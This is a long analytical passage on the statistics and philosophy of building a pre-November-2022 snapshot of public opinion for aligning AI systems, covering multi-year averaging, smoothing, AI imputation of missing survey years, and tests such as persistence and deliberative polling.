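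Americans' feelings towards minorities had also been warming before the protests. In the web surveys of the American National Election Studies, ratings of eight minority groups, including Black people, Hispanics and Muslims, were warmer in 2020 than in 2016 by nearly a third of a standard deviation. Ratings had been rising since 2012, so this increase reflects the earlier trend as well as any effect of the protests.

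Unlike a snapshot from November 2022, one from June 2020 would have caught White Americans near the peak of a shift in opinion that had partly reversed by September. The OpinionQA formula can be used to estimate the size of such differences. The American public's views of the police shifted by 0.28 on a four-point scale, so answers from just before and just after the protests could have a similarity score of at most 1 − 0.28/3, or about 0.91. Swedish answers on NATO, grouped into good, neither and bad, score 0.75 between autumn 2021 and autumn 2022. Moving the date by one year on that question makes more than twice as much difference as the protests made to Americans' views of the police.

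The later date, November 2022, is better in both cases. By then the effects of the summer of 2020 had had time to fade. The Swedish shift had already happened, and it lasted, though nobody could have been confident at the time that it would.

The table below gives the part of each first movement that was still there about three years later. For a series with readings before, just after and three years after an event, that share is

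$$\frac{y_{\text{later}} - y_{\text{before}}}{y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}}$$

Where the question changed, the table gives a rough description instead of a percentage.

| Event | Item | First movement | Share left after about three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine | Finland: supports NATO membership | From 20–30% to 76% | About all (76% in March 2025) |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Sweden: joining NATO is a good proposal | From 29% to 64% | Nearly all, judging by other questions |
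| Invasion of Ukraine | Sweden: situation in Russia very worrying | From 19% to 69% | 74% (56% in 2025) |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Sweden: supports EU membership | From 50–60% to 68% | At least 75% (66% in 2025) |
| Floyd protests | United States: unfavourable view of the police | +0.28 on a four-point scale | Unknown; partly reversed among White Americans within four months |
| Floyd protests | United States: Black Americans face discrimination | +0.19 on a five-point scale | Unknown; partly reversed among White Americans within four months |

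## Would averaging over several years remove these effects?

The makers of a snapshot could average each answer over several years, say 2018 to 2022, so that one unusual year would count for only a fifth of the result. Averaging works well against chance sampling errors, but it does much less to remove reactions that last for several years. If an event has changed opinion permanently, averaging makes the snapshot less accurate.

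### What averaging does to each part of an answer

In the model introduced earlier, a survey result is the sum of an underlying level $L$, a reaction to events $E$, an effect of the survey method $M$ and sampling error $S$. The average of $n$ yearly results is the sum of the averages of these parts, and averaging affects each part differently.

Sampling error shrinks quickly when polls are averaged, because each poll usually draws new people, so its sampling error is independent of last year's. If the error in one poll has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error in the average of $n$ equally large polls has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For example, the average of five polls, each with a margin of error of 4 points, has a margin of about 1.8 points.

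Reactions to events shrink more slowly, because a public that is anxious one year is usually still somewhat anxious the next. Let $r$ be the correlation between reactions in neighbouring years, and suppose it falls to $r^2$ for years two apart, $r^3$ for years three apart, and so on. If reactions in a single year have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar E)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)r^k\right]$$

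The sum accounts for the correlation between each pair of years. When $r$ is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the formula gives the same result as for sampling error. When $r$ is 0.7 and $n$ is 5, the bracket equals 3.08. The variance is then 62% of the single-year variance, and the standard deviation, its square root, is 78% of the single-year figure. Averaging five such years reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.6 independent years would.

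| Standard deviation left, compared with one year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ = 0 | 58% | 45% | 32% |
| $r$ = 0.5 | 78% | 67% | 51% |
| $r$ = 0.7 | 87% | 78% | 64% |
| $r$ = 0.9 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

These percentages describe a typical stretch of years, in which reactions are as likely to come early as late, but in a window ending in 2022, the big events came near the end. Suppose an event in 2020 raises some answer by 10 points, and the reaction then shrinks by 30% a year, to 7 points in 2021 and 4.9 in 2022. A snapshot from 2022 alone would be 4.9 points too high. The average for 2018 to 2022 would be almost as far off, at 4.4 points too high, and the average for 2020 to 2022 would be 7.3 points too high. Averaging can therefore increase the error, because it includes earlier years when the reaction was stronger.

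Permanent changes cause the opposite problem, because averaging understates them. If the level shifts by $d$ points and the new level holds for $m$ of the $n$ years averaged, the average moves by only $d \times m/n$. Swedish support for joining NATO rose by 35 points between 2021 and 2022, to 64%. If support had been 29% in each of the four years before 2022, the five-year average would be 36%, much closer to the level before the invasion than to the level since.

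Steady trends also make an average out of date. The average describes the middle of its window, so if opinion moves by $b$ points a year, an average ending in 2022 lags behind the 2022 level by

$$b \times \frac{n-1}{2}$$

Acceptance of same-sex relations in Gallup's polls rose by about 1.5 points a year between 2001 and 2022. At that rate, an average over the past five years is 3 points below the current level, and a ten-year average is nearly 7 points below it.

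Averaging does not remove an error that is the same every year. If people overstate their churchgoing to interviewers by 8 points, an average of twenty years of interviews will also be 8 points too high. A change of method partway through the period acts like a level shift. For example, an average of the General Social Survey's results for 2018, 2021 and 2022 would not match the results from any single method.

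### Two errors of the same size

Abortion is a good test, because the events of 2022 seem to have produced both a temporary spike and a smaller lasting rise. Gallup found that 53% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances in May 2022. The average for 2018 to 2022 was 44.4%, and the four polls since then average 48.8%. Compared with that later average, the 2022 figure was about 4 points too high and the five-year average about 4 points too low.

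The 2022 figure was 10.8 points above the average for 2018 to 2021, and the later polls have averaged 6.5 points above it, so about 60% of the jump lasted. A snapshot from 2022 alone includes the whole jump, while a five-year average includes a fifth of it. The errors match because the share that lasted happened to be about halfway between these two.

Chance could more easily explain the 2022 poll's error than the five-year average's. If these polls had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin for the gap between the 2022 poll and the later average is about 4.5 points, slightly more than the gap itself. The margin for the gap between the five-year average and the later one is only 2.7 points. Averaging reduced the random error but introduced a systematic one, because most of the weight went to years before opinion changed.

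Other Gallup questions give mixed results.

| Gallup question | 2022 alone | Average 2018–2022 | Average 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion legal in all or most circumstances | 53% | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Abortion illegal in all circumstances | 13% | 18.2% | 13.8% |
| Abortion morally acceptable | 52% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| Calls self "pro-choice" | 55% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | 71% | 67.2% | 63.5% |
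| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 71% | 67.6% | 68.3% |

The 2022 figure was closer than the five-year average to the later average on all four abortion questions, though only barely on the first. The same people answered all four, so these results are not independent. The five-year average was closer on both questions about gay rights. The single year did better where a sudden change mostly lasted, and the five-year average did better where opinion later turned back, but nobody could have known in November 2022 which questions would follow which pattern.

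The later average is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes reactions to events after 2022 and perhaps the influence of chatbots, which the snapshot is meant to exclude. It serves here only to show how much of the 2022 reading lasted.

### An average that describes no year

When opinion shifts in the middle of the window, the average can differ from opinion both before and after the shift, as it does in Pew's readings of Republicans' confidence in scientists. Kennedy and Kikuchi report five readings between January 2019 and September 2022: 82%, 85%, 77%, 63% and 63%. Their average is 74%, a level Republicans passed through only while their confidence was falling. It is 8 points below the 2019 level, 11 points above the 2022 level and 10 points above the average of the three readings since then.

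Two of the five readings come from 2020, so a plain average counts that year twice. Averaging the two 2020 readings first, and then the four years, gives 72%. A crisis often gives researchers both the money and a reason to run surveys, so an average of readings can give extra weight to the years whose influence it is meant to reduce.

Averaging would also have understated how far apart the parties were. The gap between Republicans and Democrats averaged 16 points over the five readings, but it was 26 points in September 2022 and has averaged 24 since.

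Averaging would have made a 2022 snapshot of strong confidence among Democrats a worse guide to later years, even though the rise in their confidence was brief, the kind of change averaging is supposed to remove. The five readings up to 2022 (43%, 52%, 55%, 43% and 41%) average 46.8%, and the three later ones average 40.3%. The 2022 reading alone was within a point of the later average, while the five-reading average was more than 6 points too high because it included readings from a rise that had already ended.

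### Which years should the window cover?

A longer window removes more chance error but includes older data. The table compares averages over several windows with the 48.8% average for 2023 to 2026 on Gallup's main abortion question.

| Window | Average | Difference from the later average |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53.0% | +4.3 |
| 2021–2022 | 49.0% | +0.3 |
| 2020–2022 | 47.0% | −1.8 |
| 2018–2022 | 44.4% | −4.4 |
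| 2013–2022 | 42.5% | −6.3 |
| 2015–2019 | 41.2% | −7.6 |

The two-year window happens to match the later polls almost exactly, but choosing it for that reason would mean using answers from after ChatGPT's release, which the proposal rules out. The makers of a snapshot could also put support for broadly legal abortion anywhere from 41% to 53% by changing the window, and each choice would sound reasonable. To prevent this, they would have to fix one rule for all questions before looking at the results.

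Averaging over 2020 to 2022 leaves out every year before the pandemic. It puts the share of Democrats with strong confidence in scientists at 47.8%, which is even further from the later readings than the longer average is.

Averaging surveys from 2013 to 2022 would dilute the effects of 2020–2022, but it would also describe a partly different public from that of 2022. Americans aged 18 to 26 in 2022 were too young for an adult survey in 2013, and some people who answered in 2013 had died by 2022. On issues where younger generations differ from older ones, the average would give too much weight to the views of people who had died.

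In ordinary research, an analyst would avoid the lag by centring the window on the year being described. If opinion is moving steadily, an average of 2020 to 2024 describes 2022 correctly, because the later years balance the earlier ones. But a snapshot's window has to end by November 2022, so any average will trail behind a trend.

Many surveys also have too few readings to average. The General Social Survey has three from 2018 to 2022. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) reports that it had asked 60% of its questions only once since 1972, and another 17% only twice. The World Values Survey has one British reading from 2018 to 2022 and no American one. Averaging is practical mainly for questions that pollsters such as Gallup repeat every year, and those tend to be about subjects already in the news.

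### How other fields dealt with 2020

The pandemic also disrupted reference levels that other institutions set from several years of data. The closest parallel is CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere when the industry's emissions rise above a baseline. The countries that agreed the scheme in 2016 had planned to set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. According to the industry group Airlines for America (2020), they used two years to reduce the effect of small disruptions, such as a volcanic eruption that closes a region's airspace. Forecasters had also expected emissions in 2020 to be higher than in 2019.

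Then most international flights stopped. If emissions were 100 in 2019 and 40 in 2020 (invented figures), the baseline would be their average, 70. If traffic partly recovered and emissions reached 80, airlines would have to offset 10 units while flying less than before the pandemic. On 30 June 2020, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that runs the scheme, decided to use 2019 emissions in place of 2020 emissions for the years 2021 to 2023. ICAO (2020) explained that the original rule would have placed an inappropriate economic burden on airlines and gone against what countries had intended in 2016.

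Dropping the unusual year made sense arithmetically, but it also benefited the airlines. With the example's baseline of 100, they would owe nothing until traffic had fully recovered. AIN's *IATA, Green Lobby at Odds over New Baseline for Corsia* (2020) reports that the airlines' trade association welcomed the decision and environmental groups deplored it. ICAO's *Resolution A41-22* later kept the 2019 baseline up to 2023 but lowered it to 85% of 2019 emissions for 2024 to 2035. ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 17* (2025) records a Chinese proposal to revise it again.

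A dispute over which years to drop from a values snapshot could easily go the same way. Leaving out 2022 would lower the recorded support for legal abortion, and leaving out 2021 and 2022 would raise Republicans' recorded confidence in scientists. People who liked the result would call the omitted year abnormal. The aviation council had good reason to think that its unusual year would pass, since temporary restrictions had grounded planes, but survey answers alone don't show why opinion changed or whether the change will last.

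The United States Census Bureau took the other course and kept 2020 in its five-year estimates. Its American Community Survey contacts about 3.5 million addresses a year, and for small places the bureau combines five years of answers to get enough of them. The bureau's *Period Estimates in the American Community Survey* (2022) explains that the results describe the whole period, not a particular date. The bureau pools all the answers and weights them as one dataset instead of averaging five yearly figures, which can change the result. If 1,000 people answer in one year and 40% say yes, and 4,000 answer in the next and 60% say yes, the average of the two yearly figures is 50%, but pooling the raw answers gives 56%.

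The U.S. Census Bureau warned that its 2016–2020 figures could not show the pandemic's full impact, because most of the answers predate it. Its *Our Commitment to Quality* (2022) gives the example of working from home, which rose from 4.4% of workers in 2011–2015 to 7.3% in 2016–2020. If the true figure had been 5.5% in each of the four years before the pandemic, the 7.3% average would imply about 14.5% in 2020, almost twice the five-year figure. But a gradual rise over all five years could have produced the same average, and a reader who saw only that number could not tell which had happened.

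Multi-year averages can be too slow to reflect change for people who have to act on them. In the early 2000s, oil drilling brought many male workers to rural counties in North Dakota. The U.S. Census Bureau (2019) says that local officials found it very difficult to assess how their communities were changing, because the affected counties received only five-year estimates.

The Census Bureau reweighted its 2020 survey responses before combining them with four other years to produce its five-year figures, rather than relying on the average to cancel out the problems. Completed interviews had fallen from 2.1 million in 2019 to 1.4 million, according to PRB's *Capturing COVID's Impact on the American Community Survey Across Counties*, and the people who answered differed from those who did not. The bureau reweighted the responses using government records, commercial data and the 2020 census.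 It withheld its standard one-year figures and released a limited set of experimental tables, which are described in its *Changes for 2020 ACS 1-Year Estimates*. The makers of a snapshot could partly correct the surveys of 2020 and 2021 in a similar way. They could use official records to tell whether a sample has too few poor households, but not whether it has too few people who distrust scientists, because no official record counts them.

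The Census Bureau also converts dollar amounts to the prices of the period's last year before pooling them, because a dollar bought more in 2016 than in 2020. Answers about whether the government spends too little would need a similar correction, because the budget changes every year, but no index exists for this.

Climatologists describe a place's normal weather with 30-year averages, which smooth out individual hot summers. But if the climate is warming steadily, the average at the end of those 30 years lags behind it by 14.5 years' worth of warming. Price indexes had a different problem in 2020. They weight each price by its share of household spending, and lockdowns moved spending away from travel and restaurants. The 2019 weights were therefore out of date, but the 2020 weights reflected habits that might not last.

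A mistake in any of these reference levels is temporary. The Census Bureau replaces its five-year figures every year, climatologists update their normals, statistical offices revise their price weights, and the aviation agency reviews its scheme every three years. A frozen snapshot would not be updated, so an error from choosing the wrong years would remain.

### Medians, omitted years and smoothing

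A plain average gives every year the same weight, so one extreme reading can pull the result. A single extreme year does not pull the median, which is the middle value when the readings are in order. But the median also does not reflect a lasting change that comes late in the window. If Swedish support for NATO membership had been 29% every year from 2018 to 2021, the median for 2018–2022 would be 29% regardless of how much support rose after the invasion in 2022.

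Leaving out the event years goes further than averaging. According to SHADAC's *Changes in Federal Surveys* (2021), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did this with a survey that the pandemic had made unrepresentative, combining answers from 2017 to March 2020 into a "pre-pandemic" dataset. This is a good solution when the later data are faulty, but if they are sound, leaving them out assumes that every change since the event was temporary. The snapshot would also describe the public three or four years before ChatGPT's release instead of just before it.

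Statistical smoothing is more flexible. The simplest version, the local level model, assumes that each reading is the true level plus noise, and that the true level drifts a little from year to year:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the underlying level, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that affects one reading only, and $\eta_t$ is a change that lasts. The estimate $m_t$ starts from the previous estimate and moves part of the way towards the new reading:

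$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

The fraction $K$ lies between 0 and 1. It should be higher when lasting changes are usually larger compared with the noise, so that the estimate follows new readings more closely. If the estimate is 43% and the next reading is 53%, a $K$ of 0.3 moves the estimate to 46%, and a $K$ of 0.6 moves it to 49%. A full version of the model adjusts $K$ for sample size and gaps between surveys, and it can include a separate term for a change of survey method.

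The table applies each approach to four series with five readings up to 2022. The row for years before 2020 uses the readings from 2018 and 2019, or from 2019 alone for the Pew series. For simplicity, smoothing starts from the first reading and treats the readings as evenly spaced.

| | Abortion legal in all or most circumstances | Republicans confident in scientists | Democrats with a great deal of confidence in scientists | Gay or lesbian relations acceptable |
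|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 alone | 53% | 63% | 41% | 71% |
| Mean | 44.4% | 74.0% | 46.8% | 67.2% |
| Median | 43% | 77% | 43% | 67% |
| Before 2020 only | 40.5% | 82% | 43% | 65% |
| Smoothing, $K$ = 0.3 | 45.9% | 71.9% | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Smoothing, $K$ = 0.6 | 49.3% | 65.7% | 43.3% | 69.6% |
| Average of later readings | 48.8% | 64.0% | 40.3% | 63.5% |

Smoothing with a $K$ of 0.6 has the lowest average error, at 2.8 points, followed by using the 2022 reading alone, at 3.4. The mean and the median are both off by about 6 points, and using only the years before 2020 is worst, at nearly 8. Four series are far too few to show that one method is best, especially since events moved three of them sharply. On the fourth, where opinion had been rising and then fell, the ranking is almost reversed.

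A $K$ of 0.6 also looks good only in hindsight. An analyst in 2022 would have had to estimate $K$ from earlier readings, and Gallup's abortion series would have given a much lower value. Between 2013 and 2021, the average squared change from one May to the next was 8.3, which is what sampling error alone would produce if each poll had a margin of error of 4 points. Those readings therefore contained hardly any evidence of real year-to-year movement, and an analyst who fitted a model to them would have treated most of the 2022 jump as noise, even though more than half of it turned out to be lasting.

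The model learns how opinion usually behaves, and the events of 2022 were unusual. An analyst could raise $K$ for years with major events, but that means deciding in advance that the reaction will last. Researchers normally smooth in both directions, using readings from 2023 and 2024 to help judge whether the 2022 jump was real, but the cut-off date rules this out. Downey's failed forecast of a rebound in acceptance of same-sex relations had the same weakness.

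Smoothing has one clear advantage over a plain average because it gives a range with each estimate. The range would be wide for questions with few readings or a recent jump. If a snapshot recorded those ranges, developers would at least know which of its figures they could rely on.

### Filling in the missing years

Most survey questions have only one or two readings, so another idea is to estimate the missing ones. Kim and Lee did this for the General Social Survey, using answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. They reduced each question to two possible answers. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, turns the wording of each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system learns a similar list for each survey year and for each respondent, based on their answers to other questions. It combines the three lists to estimate how likely each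 respondent was to agree, then averages the estimates across the sample using the survey's weights.

To test the system, Kim and Lee hid all the answers to about a tenth of the question-and-year combinations and had it predict them. Its estimate of public opinion was within 3 points of the real figure 51% of the time and within 5 points 74% of the time. The average error was 3.4 points for years between two years with known results, 4.6 points for years before the earliest known result and 4.9 points for years after the latest.

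These are good results for questions with almost no history. Where the training data contained only one reading, the system's average error was 5.1 points, and an ordinary trend line can't be fitted to a single reading. With two readings, the system was off by 4.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the best trend line. With more readings, the advantage largely disappeared. The best trend line had an average error of 3.0 points across all the questions where one was possible, slightly lower than the system's 3.8 across its full set.

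An average error of 3 to 5 points is large for a snapshot, because it is about the size of the lasting change in abortion attitudes that the averaging was supposed to capture. If the makers of a snapshot filled in four missing years and averaged them with one real reading, the result would look like an average of five surveys but contain little more information than one.

The system also seems to make little use of the survey year. When Kim and Lee scrambled the survey-year information, the system's score for telling people who agreed from people who disagreed fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the information about respondents lowered the score to 0.720, and scrambling the questions lowered it to 0.509. This test may understate the effect of events, because most respondents took part in only one survey, so their other answers already reflect the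 mood of that year. If so, a filled-in answer for 2021 would include the reactions of 2021, and averaging would have to remove those too.

The method also needs respondents from the year in question. It can estimate how people surveyed in 2018 would have answered a question left out that year, but the General Social Survey has no new sample between 2018 and the one it began in December 2020. For a year without a survey, Kim and Lee can only draw a smooth curve through the estimates on either side, which cannot show a sudden reaction to an event.

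For 624 combinations of question and year that the General Social Survey had missed, the system's estimates differed from other organisations' polls by an average of 12.0 points. Where the General Social Survey had asked the question itself, its real results differed from other polls by 11.2 points. Differences in wording, samples and answer options between polling organisations were much larger than the errors the system added. Filling gaps in one series with another pollster's results could therefore do more harm than leaving them empty.

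Kim and Lee found that predictions were less accurate for racial minorities than for White respondents, and less accurate for people with less education or income. The system also made people within each demographic group look more alike than they are. A snapshot completed this way would be least reliable for the groups that are already hardest to reach with surveys, and it would understate how much their members disagree. It would also let a language model write part of a record whose purpose is to keep AI from influencing the standard.

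## Which reactions to events should a snapshot keep?

Even if a statistician could work out exactly how much of each 2022 answer was a reaction to the pandemic, the war or the *Dobbs* ruling, the makers of a snapshot would still have to decide whether to remove that part. That depends on whether reactions distort what people value or help to reveal it.

### Fear and evidence

The main argument for removing reactions comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he gave special weight to considered judgements, which people make when their moral sense is likely to work without distortion. He set aside judgements made hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when people stand to gain from the answer. A woman who wants the government to have emergency powers while her father is on a ventilator may be expressing her fear, and it would be odd to hold an AI system to her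 answer for decades. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which hunger and arousal changed how people judged risks, and scarcity shifted their attention from the long term to immediate relief.

Rawls's criterion is about a person's state of mind, though, not the date. By November 2022 Americans had lived with the pandemic for more than two and a half years, and many of those who distrusted scientists were probably calm. Opinion polls rarely record whether respondents are frightened, so the makers of a snapshot would have to guess from the date of the poll.

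The argument for keeping reactions is that events give people evidence. Before 2020 few Americans had seen their health agencies handle a pandemic as disruptive as COVID-19, so they had little evidence of how well those agencies would cope with one. Someone whose trust changed after watching them at work had better grounds for her opinion than before. Similarly, once states began enforcing abortion bans after *Dobbs*, a voter could see the consequences of a loss that had been hypothetical, so her answer may have reflected her values better. She may also have been angry, but anger at something she had learned doesn't make her judgement unreliable. Rawls's method allows for such changes, because he asked people to adjust their general principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together, and events supply new cases.

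Survey answers alone do not show whether someone was frightened or had learned something. In a study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, and people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others changed more or less at random. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those from tiredness or inattention, but they found that choices alone reveal little about how and why people change their minds. Most opinion surveys reveal even less because they question each person only once.

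### No year is neutral

Both arguments assume that public opinion has an ordinary state for events to disturb, but the years before 2020 also had major events, including Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election and impeachment. *Roe* was an event too, and removing the reaction to *Dobbs* would leave in place Americans' 49 years of adapting to *Roe*. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value even in quiet times, because unequal power shapes what people come to want.

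Carroll and colleagues met the same difficulty in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. When they changed the story but kept the numbers the same, the AI's influence on Bob seemed desirable in some versions. They concluded that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine whose judgement should count. If the share of people giving some answer rises from 45% to 53%, the data look the same whether people panicked or learned something, so removing the reaction requires a standard from outside the data.

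### Four tests

The makers of a snapshot could ask whether a shift lasted, whether people would endorse it after an informed discussion, and whether it changed a basic value or only how people applied one. They could also ask whether they would treat the shift the same way if it had gone the other way. The table applies these tests to the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists and to the rise in support for legal abortion that Gallup recorded in the month of the *Dobbs* leak.

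| Test | Republicans' confidence in scientists | Support for legal abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Keep the fall | Keep about half the rise (Gallup) or none (Pew) |
| Endorsement after discussion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Symmetry | Treat Democrats' rise in confidence by the same rule | Treat Republicans' growing support for overturning *Roe* by the same rule |
| Value or application | Leave the fall out | Probably leave the rise out |

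A snapshot that kept only lasting reactions would include the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists, since nearly all of it remained in October 2025. On abortion, the result depends on the pollster. About half of the 8-point rise in Gallup's polls between May 2021 and May 2022 has lasted, while Pew's figure has returned to its level before the leak. But a reaction can last without having merit. A prejudice can last for centuries, and people may hold on to an opinion only because their party's leaders keep repeating it.

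The makers of a snapshot can check themselves for political bias by applying the same standard to opposite reactions. In 2020, strong confidence in scientists rose among Democrats before falling back. Anyone who dismisses the fall among Republicans as panic should be ready to dismiss the rise among Democrats too, or give a reason that doesn't depend on which way opinion moved. The *Dobbs* leak also produced opposite reactions. Support for legal abortion rose in Gallup's poll, while Republicans in the panel study by Clark and colleagues became more willing to see *Roe* overturned. It would be suspicious to call the first reaction learning and the second deference to the Court. This check can't show whether to keep either reaction, but it needs no new data and makes it harder to choose results by politics.

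For the last test, the makers would check whether the priorities behind an answer had changed. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell, but their views on spending for scientific research hardly changed, which suggests that they still valued the research itself. On abortion, Clark and colleagues found no change in moral opposition between the leak and the ruling. But the share of people who told Gallup that abortion is morally acceptable rose by 5 points that May, so the evidence that people's priorities stayed the same and only their application changed is weaker for abortion.

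A snapshot would keep the change in confidence in scientists under the persistence test, because the change lasted, but not under the value test, because it affected only an evaluation. The results are reversed for the fall in Dutch support for democratic standards early in the pandemic, which was apparently temporary but came close to a change in basic values. A snapshot's makers would have to decide which test takes priority, and that decision would affect the record more than any refinement of the statistics.

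### Persistence needs the excluded years

The persistence test works fairly well for events early in the period. By September 2022, Pew could already show that the Democrats' rise in confidence was over. But ChatGPT was released only five months after *Dobbs* and nine months after the invasion of Ukraine. Only later surveys, which the proposal excludes, can show whether reactions to those two events lasted.

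One reply is to use later data only to classify a shift as temporary or lasting, and to take the recorded figure from before the cut-off. Suppose the rule is to keep a shift if at least half of it lasts. Gallup's figure for legal abortion was 45% in 2021 and 53% in 2022, so the shift would be kept if later polls averaged at least 49%. The polls from 2023 to 2026 average just under 48.8%, so the snapshot would record 45%. If they had averaged a quarter of a point more, it would record 53%. An influence from AI far too small for any poll to detect could therefore change the record by 8 points.

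Keeping only the share of a shift that lasted avoids this jump, but it defeats the purpose of the cut-off. The recorded figure would be

$$y_{\text{before}} + \frac{y_{\text{later}} - y_{\text{before}}}{y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}}\,(y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}) = y_{\text{later}}$$

The terms cancel, so the snapshot records the later figure, including whatever AI contributed to it. Using only the first few months after the cut-off would limit AI's contribution, but a single poll is a poor guide. Gallup's figure was 47% in May 2023 and 51% a year later.

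Researchers could instead look at people or places with little AI use. If Americans who never use chatbots kept their 2022 opinions and frequent users did not, the difference might reflect AI's influence. But people who avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age and education, and chatbots may still influence them through the articles they read and the friends they talk to. Comparing countries works even less well for *Dobbs*, because opinion in a country where few people use AI doesn't show how Americans without AI would have reacted to an American ruling.

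The makers could also accept the uncertainty and publish a range, from the last reading before the event to the last one before the cut-off. The range would be 63–82% for Republicans' confidence in scientists and 45–53% for support for legal abortion in all or most circumstances. A range does little harm when both ends lead to the same decision, as they would for a system that only needed to know whether most Republicans had confidence in scientists. The abortion range includes 50%, so a system that followed the majority would have no clear instruction and would need a separate rule, such as presenting both positions or leaving the choice to the user. Of the three replies, publishing a range is the most faithful to the proposal, because it uses no later answers and shows what was still unknown in November 2022.

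### What people think after discussion

Testing whether people endorse a shift after discussion also requires no data from after November 2022, if the discussion took place before then. A deliberative poll is designed to show what people would think if they had time and good information. Researchers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to discuss the issues, and then repeat the survey.

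*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed the proposals in groups of about 13 with trained moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires, which reduced the pressure to agree with the group. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part.

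| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

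The control group hardly changed, but among participants, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most sharply. Democrats also warmed to the opposing party by 13 points on a 100-point feeling thermometer, and Republicans by 14. The choice of briefing materials could have steered the results, but an advisory committee with differing views had checked them for balance, and opinions did not all move in one political direction. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which would fit Rawls's idea of a considered judgement.

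Most of the changes in participants' policy views did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 answers into a score from most liberal to most conservative. By July 2020 participants had moved a long way back towards their original positions, and their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. The weekend seemed to affect how people voted. In October 2020 Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group, a difference the researchers attribute largely to greater political engagement.

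By the persistence test, a snapshot should therefore discard the opinions people reached in Dallas, although these were closer to considered judgements than any ordinary poll answer. Fishkin and colleagues do not think the reversal matters for consulting the public, because people's judgement just after the discussion can still serve as a recommendation, even after memories fade and they return to their usual friends and news sources. This is persuasive if the aim is to find people's best judgement on an issue, but less so if the snapshot is supposed to represent views that people recognise as their own, since most participants would have given different answers a year later.

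*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a second event, held online in September 2021, in which 962 people discussed climate and energy. Their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Republicans became more supportive of reducing emissions, and Democrats more supportive of new nuclear power plants. The researchers surveyed the participants and a control group of 661 again a year later, close to the midterm elections of November 2022. An automated moderator, which the researchers call "AI-assisted", ran the small groups. It limited each contribution to 45 seconds, prompted quiet participants and intervened when someone was uncivil. This is a much smaller role than that of a chatbot that argues a case, but even these opinions were not formed entirely without AI.

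None of this shows whether people would endorse their reactions to events. The questions that divided the parties in Dallas did not include abortion or trust in scientists, and the 2021 event was about climate and energy. In October 2020, Fishkin and colleagues asked the Dallas participants and a control group to rate the federal government's response to COVID-19. The two groups gave the same ratings after adjusting for earlier policy views, but the participants had never discussed the pandemic together.

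A single deliberative poll after *Dobbs* would not have been enough either, because discussion can move opinion much further than the event did. Suppose support for some policy rises from 45% to 53% after a ruling, and then to 70% among people who discuss it. The final figure doesn't show whether they endorsed the initial 8-point rise. Researchers would need to hold the same discussion with different samples before and after the ruling. If support after discussion was 70% both times, the ruling added nothing to the effect of discussion. If it was 70% before the ruling and 76% after, 6 points of the reaction remained after discussion. The organisers would also have to agree on what counts as good information about abortion or lockdowns, which is part of the dispute.

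It is too late to run the missing experiments without AI influence. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes an event for more than 400 young voters in July 2024, over a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

### Recording only general values

The makers could avoid most of these decisions by recording only general values, such as how much weight people give to security, achievement or the welfare of others. These values tend to persist, and Kanwal and Tran add that people often keep their goals while changing how they pursue them. Such a snapshot would leave out trust in scientists, support for NATO and opinions of the Supreme Court, where the events of 2020–2022 had some of their largest effects. It would also stay useful for longer, because an AI system in 2030 could apply the public's concern for security to that year's threats without having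 to interpret a 2022 answer about whether the defence budget was too small.

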